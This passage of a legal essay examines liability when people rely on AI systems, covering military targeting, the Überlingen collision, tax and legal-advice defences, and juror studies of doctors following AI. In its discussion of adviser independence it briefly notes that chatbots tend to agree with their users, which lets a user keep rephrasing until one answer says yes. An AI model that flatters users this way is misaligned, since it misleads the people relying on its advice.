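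Israeli intelligence officers anonymously gave a different account to the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 men as suspected militants and was wrong about up to ten percent of them, and that some analysts spent about twenty seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) relies heavily on this and other press reporting. The officers' allegations are serious and come from people who say they took part, but they are untested. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) found that no prosecutor anywhere had yet brought a case over war crimes committed with AI-enabled targeting.

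Scharf and Bazzy also attribute roughly 25,000 deaths to strikes on targets AI had identified. Their footnote does not show how they reached this figure, so it is not a safe basis for any conclusion.

If the officers' figures are right, an analyst who approves one name takes about a one-in-ten risk of a mistake, far short of the near-certainty that ICC judges have required. On the same figures, a commander who approves the whole list can expect up to 3,700 mistakes. The commander therefore knew much more about the errors than any one analyst did, though this does not prove that the commander meant to attack civilians. This makes the officers' account stronger evidence against the people who set the checking procedure than against those who followed it.

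Israel announced that it had killed Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, in an attack in October 2023. According to the *New York Times* report that Scharf and Bazzy cite, an AI tool had estimated his location from intercepted calls, and commanders approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. More than 125 civilians died. If this is accurate, the question is whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive compared with the military advantage. The commanders could judge that without knowing how the tool worked, so its opacity would not excuse them.

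### Second-guessing a system that sees more

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson gives the best argument for excusing someone who follows a decision-support system. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In the second game it made a move that it estimated a human would make only once in 10,000 times. The move baffled expert commentators but proved decisive.

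Simpson expects military systems to produce similar surprises, such as a recommendation to send a tank into streets where commanders would normally send infantry. A commander who rejects every strange recommendation loses much of the advantage of having the system. But she can't assess these recommendations by the usual principles of tactics, because they depart from those principles. She can rely only on the system's general reliability, which is the responsibility of the officials who tested and authorised it. Simpson concludes that if she uses the system as instructed, she is not to blame when it goes wrong, and that any blame falls on those who authorised it and regulate its use.

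This is persuasive for decisions about where to send one's own forces, but much weaker for decisions about whom to attack. AlphaGo could choose only among moves that the rules of Go allowed, so its surprising move was certain to be legal, whereas a targeting recommendation may be illegal. People can also often use other sources to check the facts that matter to its legality, such as whether families live in a building. Even a commander who lacks the expertise to judge a brilliant tactic may be able to recognise a playground in a photograph. Walker-Munro recommends comparing the system's output with aerial, satellite or ground surveillance, and says that good past performance does not guarantee that the system will be right in the next case.

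But sometimes there is no time to check. Simpson imagines a ship's defence system that must hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to authorise it. Nobody could make 1,000 decisions in that time, so the operator is there only as a formality, and a navy that used the arrangement to shift liability onto a sailor would be exploiting that sailor. Similarly, Bo notes that investigators and the public have often blamed pilots for aviation accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She expects future cases to depend less on who intended an attack and more on who failed to supervise the system and which errors they could foresee.

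Scharf and Bazzy want courts to hold those people responsible by extending existing rules. International law can convict commanders who should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent them. Scharf and Bazzy would treat the AI as a "digital subordinate" and apply this rule to those who develop, buy and deploy it, as well as to field commanders. Because the AI would rank below the human, a commander could not use obedience to it as an excuse.

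Command responsibility normally requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and Coco points out that, on the orthodox view, the subordinate must be human. An AI can't have the required state of mind, and the operator who trusted it may have made an honest mistake. In that case, there is no crime for the commander to answer for.

Scharf and Bazzy's other route is accessory liability, which covers people who help others to commit crimes. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. But Katanga knew that the group he helped shared a criminal purpose. The precedent would fit an official who supplied a targeting system to a unit that he knew was murdering civilians, but not one who supplied a faulty system to a unit that was trying to obey the law. To convict the second official, legislators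 would probably need to create an offence of recklessness or negligence, which Coco suggests they consider.

### The Überlingen collision

Airliner crews must obey the commands of a collision-avoidance system known as TCAS. The system exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether two aircraft are about to collide. If so, it commands one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS uses fixed rules and does not learn from data.

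On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane, a Boeing 757, were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on crossing courses. The Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, most of them children. The Boeing had two pilots. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled this airspace from Zurich, where Peter Nielsen was covering two workstations while his only colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on his screen and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him. The last minute went as follows:

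- 43 seconds before the collision, Nielsen noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend.
- Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the device said to climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was sending them down.
- 29 seconds before the collision, Nielsen, who could not see the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction. The Tupolev continued to descend.
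- 13 seconds before, the Boeing's crew radioed that they were descending on a TCAS command. Nielsen was dealing with another aircraft and did not take it in.
- Eight seconds before, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster.

The planes collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board, because one crew followed the controller and the other followed the machine. Everyone could have survived if both crews had followed the same one.

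German investigators found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the main safeguard, so the crew had not ignored a clear rule. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in 2001 after a similar conflict between a controller's instructions and TCAS. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports responding to a TCAS command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. Until the conflict is over, the controller is also not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre.

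Nielsen never stood trial, because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed him in 2004. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four other Skyguide employees of negligent homicide, giving three managers suspended prison sentences and a project leader a fine. It acquitted four more. In 2006 a German court held Germany liable to the Tupolev's airline for Skyguide's failures in German airspace, but the parties settled before the appeal was decided. Spanish courts later ordered Honeywell and ACSS, the American companies behind the TCAS equipment, to compensate some of the victims' families.

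Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) warn in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* that the law may blame the wrong person, for instance a human operator simply for being nearest. In this case, the criminal court convicted people further up the organisation, who were responsible for how Skyguide staffed the night shift and managed the maintenance work.

### Why compulsory obedience made sense there

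Aviation law requires pilots to follow TCAS, so they owe this duty to the authorities and not to the device. The duty is defensible mainly because TCAS coordinates the commands it gives to the two aircraft. If each crew used its own judgment, both might descend, but if both obey, they will move apart. A pilot's doubts are therefore a poor reason to disobey, even if the pilot is usually right.

TCAS also has a narrow task. It can tell pilots to climb, descend or adjust their vertical speed, but it can't order an attack. It updates its information faster than a controller's radar did in 2002, and pilots have only seconds to act. They practise the response and know the exceptions. The rule relieves the controller of responsibility for the manoeuvre, so nobody has to guess afterwards whose instruction should have prevailed. A pilot who follows the command properly doesn't need an excuse, because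 the law requires pilots to follow it.

Targeting systems lack most of these features. The Patriot operators also had very little time, but their machine had to classify an unknown object as hostile or not, and obeying it meant killing whoever was inside. A rule requiring them always to obey would have made that error more certain. Distrusting a system can also get people killed. Coco notes that the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, reportedly put too little trust in their computer's assessment. That case supports better training and displays, but it does not justify a general duty to obey.

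The case for a duty to obey the warehouse dispatcher is also weak. A pallet can wait two minutes without serious harm while someone reads the label, and no second worker depends on the first one's instant obedience. If the logistics firm still wants its staff to obey without question, it should first test the dispatcher on dangerous combinations of goods, block those it can identify, and write down when workers must stop. A worker who then followed an instruction with no visible sign of danger would have a good answer to a charge of carelessness, but one who put an oxidiser beside fuel with the warning in plain view would not.

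## Testing the excuse of relying on advice

Most people who follow an AI haven't been ordered to. They ask a question and act on the answer because they think it is right. Suppose the warehouse manager had asked a chatbot, months before the fire, how far the fire code required oxidisers to be from fuel, and that the chatbot had given too short a distance, which the manager then used to mark out the bays. The manager couldn't claim to have been following orders, but could say that it was reasonable to trust the answer. American courts have long heard this excuse from people who relied on lawyers and accountants, and since at least 2000 from people who relied on tax software.

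### What a lawyer's advice can prove

In American criminal trials, a lawyer's advice can be evidence that the accused did not have the guilty state of mind that the offence requires. The Ninth Circuit's *4.11 Advice of Counsel*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, has three conditions:

1. Before acting, the accused told a lawyer all the material facts.
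2. The lawyer gave advice on the specific course of action that the accused then took.
3. The accused reasonably followed the advice in good faith.

A U.S. Department of Justice brief lists much the same elements, but specifies a "competent" lawyer.

The Ninth Circuit's commentary explains that relying on a lawyer's advice is not a separate defence. Fraud, for example, requires an intent to defraud. Someone who described a whole plan to a lawyer and was told it was legal probably had no such intent, so the advice may leave a jury with reasonable doubt. JD Supra reports that the federal appeals court in New York took the same view in a fraud case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2006) calls such reliance an affirmative defence, but treats the advice as relevant only to whether the accused knew the act was illegal.

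The Supreme Court held in 1908, in a passage quoted in *United States v. Hoopes*, that nobody can knowingly break the law and then use a lawyer's advice as a defense. More recently, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld fraud convictions despite evidence that the defendants had relied on counsel, because a reasonable jury could still find that they meant to defraud.

Advice may be irrelevant to offences that do not require awareness of wrongdoing. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, defied a subpoena from the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. He said his lawyer had told him that his testimony was protected by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential. Contempt of Congress requires a "willful" refusal. The advice could lead to acquittal if "willful" means that he knew the refusal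 was unlawful, but it makes no difference if the word means only that he refused on purpose. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in *United States' Response to Defendant's Supplemental Brief* (2022) that a lawyer's advice is a defence only where it negates the intent that the offence requires. Bannon spent four months in prison, but the Supreme Court vacated the lower court's ruling in April 2026, according to NPR's *Supreme Court clears the way for Bannon contempt case to be dismissed* (2026), so the case is no longer a reliable guide to what "willful" means.

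A chatbot is not a lawyer, so a defendant who relied on one could not expect a judge to give the jury this instruction. The chat could still be evidence, because the jury has to decide what the defendant believed, and people can form an honest belief about the law from a chatbot. Jurors might find the chat less convincing than a letter from a law firm.

Outside the criminal courts, relying on advice is often no defence. Krafton could not have defended a broken contract by showing that it trusted ChatGPT, and in the neighbour's negligence claim the manager's chat would matter only as evidence of reasonable care.

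### Reasonable cause in tax law

American tax penalties are a closer model for the manager's case. A taxpayer who made a mistake can often avoid a penalty by showing "reasonable cause", which depends on how carefully the taxpayer behaved. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court set out what someone who relied on an adviser must show:

- the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance
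- the taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information
- the taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgement

*Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* arose from employee-benefit schemes that insurance salesmen had set up. Businesses bought life insurance through the schemes and deducted the cost from their taxable income. The court disallowed deductions and upheld penalties.

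Courts look closely at the evidence for each condition. Federal Tax Procedure (2026), a blog, describes a case in which a business called George's claimed research credits on the advice of a consultancy, alliantgroup. The consultants spent three years on the study and had access to staff from executives to field technicians. Another firm verified facts for them. The court found that the taxpayers had relied on the consultants in good faith.

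*Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties*, from Current Federal Tax Developments, describes a case in which the court upheld penalties against a mother and son who ran a used-car dealership. They had trusted two bookkeepers and a tax preparer, but they had never looked into the preparer's qualifications or reviewed the returns he prepared. They also could not prove that they had given these people the right documents.

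The Supreme Court had already limited the excuse in *United States v. Boyle* (1985). Robert Boyle was the executor of his mother's estate and hired a lawyer to file its tax return. He called several times to check on progress and was told there was plenty of time. But the lawyer had left the deadline off his calendar, and the return was filed three months late. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) imposed a penalty of $17,124.45.

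Chief Justice Burger, writing for a unanimous court, held that Boyle had to pay. A taxpayer doesn't need expert knowledge to find out a deadline and check that the return was filed. Advice on whether any tax is owed is different, because most taxpayers cannot spot an expert's mistake about the law. Requiring them to get a second opinion would defeat the purpose of consulting the expert.

This distinction is useful for AI because it depends on what the user could have known without help. The worker who put the oxidiser beside the fuel could have read the hazard label, much as Boyle could have looked up the date. The manager who asked a technical question about distances in the fire code is closer to a taxpayer with a question about tax law.

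The division is less clear when software also carries out the task. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024), a set of proposals from the official who represents taxpayers within the IRS, argues that *Boyle* made sense when people mailed paper returns but not now that most leave electronic filing to preparers or software. The courts have not adopted this view. The Journal of Accountancy's *Taxpayer lacks reasonable cause for CPA's failure to e-file his returns* describes a court applying *Boyle* to a taxpayer whose accountant failed to file electronically. A user whose AI agent said it would submit a form but never did would probably be in the same position.

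### Company directors and their experts

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a more generous rule for directors. Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and committees. They can also rely on "any other person" about matters they reasonably believe are within that person's professional or expert competence, if the company chose the person with reasonable care.

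An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, argues that an AI is not a person in this sense, so a board can rely only on the people who use and validate the AI. That fits the wording, but it still lets boards rely on AI output indirectly in many cases. If a finance director presents an AI-generated forecast, the board is relying on an officer's report, and the section has no rule about how officers must prepare their reports.

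Delaware still protects only informed reliance, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), Columbia Law School's blog on companies and markets. Directors who use AI to monitor a company do not have to understand how the AI works internally, but they must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it. A board that knew the finance director had pasted in an unchecked answer would have trouble claiming this protection. The warehouse manager could not claim it at all, because section 141(e) covers only directors.

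### Official statements and government chatbots

Courts are more willing to excuse a mistake about the law when the government caused it. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, has a defence for people who reasonably rely on an official statement of the law that later proves wrong. The statement can be an interpretation by the body that enforces the law. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), members of a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions. Ohio law gave them no such right, and the state prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions of those the commission had misled.

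Tax practice has a similar exception. A footnote in *Boyle* lists eight reasons the IRS accepted for filing late, including wrong advice from an IRS officer or employee.

Suppose the warehouse manager had used a chatbot on the fire authority's own website. The authority should not punish people for doing what it told them they could do, and that seems just as true if a program wrote the answer. The authority chose the program and can test and correct it. But nobody at the authority had adopted the answer as its interpretation of the code, and a chatbot is not an "officer or employee", the term used in the IRS's list.

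I expect a court would first consider whose chatbot it was. A tourist board has no power to interpret the fire code, so its chatbot's answers about oxidisers would not count. A notice that the answers are not official would also make reliance less reasonable. But if an authority tells businesses to take their questions to its chatbot and disowns every answer in small print, I find it hard to see why the businesses alone should bear the consequences of a wrong one.

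### Tax software in court

The usual starting point for tax software is *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), in which the Tax Court remarked that a program is only as good as the information its user enters. *The Perpetual Burden of Carryover Substantiation*, from Current Federal Tax Developments, describes the case of Gerald and Jean Beacom, in which the court repeated the remark in August 2026. TurboTax had carried a tax credit forward from one of the Beacoms' returns to the next for years. They thought the credit dated from between 1999 and 2005, but a flood in 2008 had destroyed their papers. When they used $11,057 of it for 2021, the IRS disallowed the credit and added a penalty of $2,211.40.

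The court upheld the penalty because TurboTax was not a professional adviser and the couple had made no reasonable effort to reconstruct the missing records. The couple also cited an IRS guide that they thought let them discard records after seven years. The court held that they had misread it, because the seven years ran from the return on which they used the credit.

A business came closer to winning in 2025. Dealers Auto Auction, a car auction house in Phoenix, had to report to the IRS any cash payments above $10,000. After failing to do so in 2014, it bought a program called AuctionMaster to help. In 2016 the program generated 116 reports, but the IRS found 266 more were missing. The IRS proposed penalties of $118,140, and the company blamed the software for the missing reports.

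According to Gray Reed, a law firm, the Tax Court rejected the IRS's "blanket assertion" that a software malfunction can never be reasonable cause. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner* adds that *Boyle* did not rule out the excuse, because the company's complaint was that the program had failed to alert it that a report was due. But the company could not prove that the program had malfunctioned, or that its staff had installed it correctly and entered accurate data. The company should also have noticed that the number of reports had fallen from at least 212 in 2014 to 116.

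Jiaxing Huang had better evidence of her program's advice. Her parents, who lived abroad, gave her money in 2015 and 2016 to help her move to the United States and buy a house. Recipients of large foreign gifts must report them, but TurboTax's guidance for users who had received a gift was "you don't report anything". Huang learned of the rule in 2018 and promptly filed the forms. The IRS charged her more than $91,000 in penalties, which it later reduced to $36,495.50.

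In *Huang v. United States* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss Huang's claim for a refund. She had a screenshot of TurboTax's advice, was inexperienced in tax and had corrected the mistake quickly. The judge set out the *Neonatology* test but did not decide that TurboTax was a competent professional. He had to accept her account as true at that stage, and held only that it could amount to reasonable cause. The same court had rejected an excuse based on TurboTax in 2018, but at a later stage of that case, when it could consider the evidence.

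*Zhang v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026), from the same court, has similar facts. Jinming Zhang filed with TurboTax and did not report $287,108 in wedding gifts from her family in China. The IRS conceded that her claim of reasonable cause should go forward, so the judge did not have to rule on it. Zhang's master's degree in accounting may count against her, because tax regulations make a person's education relevant to whether relying on advice was reasonable.

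The outcomes differ partly because the Beacoms' program repeated a figure that nobody could verify, whereas Huang's gave her a wrong answer about the law. Huang also needed only a plausible claim, while the other two needed proof. Dealers Auto also had a warning in its own figures.

A chatbot that answers legal questions is more like Huang's program than the Beacoms'. But TurboTax showed its users a fixed statement, which Huang could still find years later. A chatbot's answer depends on the question, and its wording may change each time, so a user who did not save the conversation may be unable to prove what the chatbot advised.

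American courts do not appear to have ruled yet on whether relying on generative AI can be reasonable cause. The Tax Court's 2026 *Clinco* decision, discussed in the Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions*, concerned invented legal citations. *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research* (Wood, 2026) reports that the Taxpayer Advocate Service, a unit of the IRS, thinks relying on AI tax advice is unlikely to be reasonable unless a tax professional has vetted it. That view is some evidence of how the IRS will respond, but it does not bind a court, and the page Wood links to dates from June 2024, when chatbots were much less capable.

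### What *Heppner* decided

The best-known ruling on legal work done with a chatbot concerns confidentiality. Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a subpoena and learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and Heppner tried to stop prosecutors from reading them.

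In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect Heppner's exchanges with Claude. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and the exchanges were not confidential because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Rakoff thought the purpose of the exchanges was a closer question, but he noted that Claude disclaims giving legal advice and that Heppner had consulted it on his own initiative.

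Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation. The argument failed because he was not acting for his lawyers when he wrote the reports. Rakoff suggested that if the lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent for the purposes of privilege.

The ruling does not decide whether relying on an AI can show good faith. Heppner used Claude to prepare a defence after the alleged fraud, so he could not have relied on those chats during any of the alleged acts. Payne & Fears' *Risks of Using an AI Chatbot for Legal Advice* (2026) obscures this by comparing him to an executive who asks a chatbot whether a company's plans are legal. Its more careful endnote limits the narrowest reading of the ruling to publicly available chatbots that a party uses without a request from counsel.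 Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) likewise rejects the claim that using AI in legal matters automatically waives privilege. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected work that a party prepared with AI.

Rakoff quoted an article that describes legal privilege as depending on a human relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and "is subject to discipline". He was explaining why some conversations deserve secrecy, not judging whether a person acted reasonably. But a judge who thinks a lawyer's licence matters for privilege may think it also matters when someone claims to have relied on advice.

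### An AI adviser against each element

The case for relying on an AI has improved most on the element of competence. The dealership owners lost partly because they had no evidence of their preparer's qualifications. An AI user could offer the system's test results, ideally for the same version and the same kind of question. A high score on income tax questions would be weak evidence that the system is competent to advise on storing chemicals.

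None of the tests lists the adviser's independence as a separate condition, but it affects whether reliance was reasonable and in good faith. The salesmen in *Neonatology* had an interest in the schemes they sold. A storage-rack seller's chatbot might have a similar bias, and the manager ought to be wary if it says closely spaced racks are legal. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. A client who wants a particular answer must pay each new lawyer, whereas someone using a chatbot can rephrase the question 20 times in an afternoon for almost nothing. If the first 19 answers were no, relying on a yes from the twentieth is poor evidence of good faith.

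Full disclosure is easier to prove with a chatbot, because the log contains exactly what the user typed, but it may be harder to achieve. A good lawyer asks about facts that the client did not know were important, but a chatbot may answer without asking. The IRS argued that Huang had not claimed to have entered complete and accurate information about each gift. In the warehouse, the manager might have typed "oxidiser" without naming the chemical or the quantity, and the correct distance could depend on both.

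Good faith requires the user to have believed the advice, which is harder to show if the AI gave a disclaimer. When prosecutors in *Heppner* asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2861. Defense* (2023), a jury instruction for state tax offences, covers advice from someone who claimed to be a qualified professional, so it does not fit an AI that denies being one. But disclaimers are so common that many users probably stop reading them, and a specific, confidently worded answer can be more persuasive than a general warning above it.

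The rules do not list having someone answerable for the advice as an element, but they imply it through words such as "attorney", "professional" and "person". A client can sue a careless lawyer, and the profession can take away the lawyer's licence. Nobody can do either to a chatbot. Cases such as *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* may help settle the separate question of whether its developer must answer instead.

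An accountant who uses AI can fill this gap. Gray Reed notes that courts have yet to decide whether a taxpayer can rely on such an accountant. The *Neonatology* test seems to cover this situation, because the client relies on the accountant's judgement and the accountant remains responsible for the advice. The client would have a weaker case if they knew that the accountant forwarded the AI's answers without reading them.

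### Whether accuracy should be enough

Suppose an accountant and an AI each get 2% of tax questions wrong. Burger's reasoning in *Boyle* then seems to protect the clients of both. Neither client can detect the mistake, and requiring a second opinion would defeat the purpose of asking. The client who used the AI was no more careless than the other, and perhaps could not afford an accountant. If reasonable cause depends on the taxpayer's conduct, penalizing only one of them is hard to justify.

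The usual reply is that the excuse depends on licensing and accountability as well as accuracy. A licence lets a layperson find a competent adviser without testing one. Accountants who give bad advice may have to compensate the client and can lose their livelihood, so they have a reason to refuse to approve something dubious. If a court excuses the client, the accountant can still answer for the mistake, whereas if it excuses the user of an AI system and the developer has validly disclaimed liability, there may be nobody left to do so.

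Scale makes the problem worse. An accountant's misunderstanding affects only that accountant's clients, but a popular AI could give the same wrong answer to a million people, and excusing all of them might leave a rule unenforced for a year. But a million people who make the same mistake are unlikely to all be careless. The judge in *Huang* noted that the IRS eventually cancels more than two-thirds of penalties like Huang's, and took this as a sign that confusion was common. Getting the developer to correct the answer would be cheaper than penalising each user.

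The reply is persuasive under Delaware's section 141(e), because the legislature wrote "person" and required the company to choose that person with care. It is weak in a criminal trial for an offence that requires knowledge of illegality, because the jury has to decide what the accused believed, and an adviser's licence is only one reason someone might believe the advice.

Reasonable cause falls between the two. The AI's accuracy ought to count in the user's favour, and a court that ignored good evidence of it would penalise people for behaving sensibly. But the user should also have to show that the AI was reliable on that kind of question, that it had the relevant facts, and that nothing in the answer or the circumstances gave reason to doubt it. If the developer promised to pay any penalties its advice caused, that would remove much of the remaining objection.

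The strength of the excuse also depends on the stakes. Paying an accountant to check an AI's answer about a small tax deduction could cost more than the deduction is worth. The warehouse manager, however, was deciding where to keep chemicals that could burn down the building next door, and could have phoned a fire safety engineer to confirm one distance.

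## Judging professionals who follow or reject an AI's recommendation

The fire safety engineer might have asked an AI too. If the engineer then gave the manager the wrong distance, the neighbour's lawyers would consider a claim against the engineer. The manager could say he lacked the knowledge to check the answer, but an engineer, a doctor or a lawyer can't, because clients pay them for that knowledge.

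### The professional standard of care

The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a competent member of a profession. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, describe the traditional American test, which compares a doctor's skill and knowledge with what other doctors normally have. Expert witnesses for each side tell the jury what normal practice is. Some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, so a jury can find that the normal practice was itself careless. In England, under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, although a court can reject those doctors' view if it has no logical basis.

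These tests have no special rule for AI. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that American law holds physicians accountable for malpractice whether or not they used AI. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* compares a doctor who carelessly uses a flawed recommendation to one who misreads a diagnostic test.

There are four possible combinations:

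| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor followed it** | The patient usually gets the right treatment. | The patient may be harmed. Was it reasonable to trust the AI? |
| **The doctor rejected it** | The patient may be harmed. Was it reasonable to overrule the AI? | The doctor has usually prevented harm. |

Lawsuits mostly arise when a patient gets the wrong treatment because the doctor followed wrong advice from the AI or rejected correct advice. A wrong decision is not necessarily negligent, because the court has to judge it by what the doctor knew or should have known at the time. A doctor who rejected correct advice because a blood test pointed to another disease may have acted well. A doctor who approves every recommendation unread is careless even when the AI is right, but unharmed patients have nothing to claim for.

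### The learned-intermediary rule

American companies that sell prescription drugs or medical devices must warn of the dangers. Under the learned-intermediary rule, a company can normally meet this duty by adequately warning the doctor, and need not warn the patient. The doctor is the best person to warn because he or she knows the patient, can understand a technical warning and decides on the treatment. The rule's name comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals court decision.

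Suppose the developer of a scan-reading AI warns hospitals that the system misses one brain bleed in ten among patients over 80. A radiologist relies on its all-clear for a 90-year-old and misses a bleed. If a court applied the rule, the patient could not complain that the developer had failed to warn them personally. The warning would also be evidence against the radiologist, who should have known that the all-clear was less reliable for someone of that age.

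The rule has limits. The radiologist would learn nothing about patients over 80 from a notice that "AI can make mistakes", so a court could find it inadequate. The rule covers only warnings, so a developer that gave a good warning could still be liable for a defective design. Some courts have refused to apply the rule to mass vaccination, where no doctor considers each patient individually. The same objection would apply to an AI whose output goes into treatment with only a formal sign-off.

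It is unsettled how far the rule covers diagnostic software. But the RISE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would use similar reasoning to protect AI developers whose customers are professionals. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC that software companies usually face little liability in these cases, "leaving individual practitioners in hospitals holding the bag".

### Following the AI on a cancer dose

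American juries decide many malpractice trials, and researchers have tested how jurors might judge a doctor who used AI. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues asked a representative sample of American adults to read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used a system called Oncology-AI. Depending on the version they read, the system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unorthodox 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed her.

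Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. Of the 2,060 people who finished, the researchers analysed 1,356, having excluded most of the others for failing comprehension checks. The average ratings were:

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
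|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times the standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Following the AI's recommendation raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI recommended it. Participants therefore gave nearly twice as much weight to the AI's support as to standard practice. Some legal scholars had instead predicted that the law would discourage doctors from following unorthodox AI advice.

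Every version in the experiment ended in harm, so the AI was wrong whenever the doctor accepted its advice and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants may have been punishing doctors for ignoring advice that turned out to be correct rather than for departing from an AI as such, and the results can't show which.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults. They found the same pattern, but the AI's support added only 0.42 points and the standard dose 0.29. They call this a replication, which is fair for the direction of the effects, but the effect of the AI's support was only a third as large as before. The question wording and recruitment method had also changed, so the smaller effect does not prove that the public has become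 less impressed by AI.

They also asked 248 German doctors, because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. These doctors rated a colleague who followed the AI at about 6 out of 7, whichever dose it recommended. Their lowest rating, 5.31, was for a colleague who rejected the AI's recommendation of the standard dose. The doctors all came from four academic hospitals and may have less experience judging negligence than court-appointed experts.

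### Radiologists who overruled the AI

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied a different kind of mistake, in which a radiologist misses something on a scan. In their experiment, published in NEJM AI in 2025, 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. The participants were members of the public, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

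The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. Two of them disclosed an error rate for the AI. A false omission rate of 1% means that 1% of the scans the AI clears are in fact abnormal, and a false discovery rate of 50% means that half of the scans it flags are in fact normal. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient or the patient's family:

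| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, with a false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, with a false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for overruling a correct AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI made no significant difference to their judgments unless they also learned how rarely the AI missed anything. Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in both cases, though less in the cancer one.

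The 50% rate means that each flag had an even chance of marking a real brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. The participants seem to have taken the rate as a sign that the AI was unreliable, which is understandable but questionable.

The 1% rate can mislead too, because it depends on how common bleeds are. If only one scan in 100 shows a bleed, a useless program that cleared every scan would also have a false omission rate of 1%. A jury that hears an error rate therefore also needs to know what share of the scans were abnormal.

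In a later experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, the team tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a patient with a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but is dangerous when the brain is bleeding, and suffered permanent brain damage.

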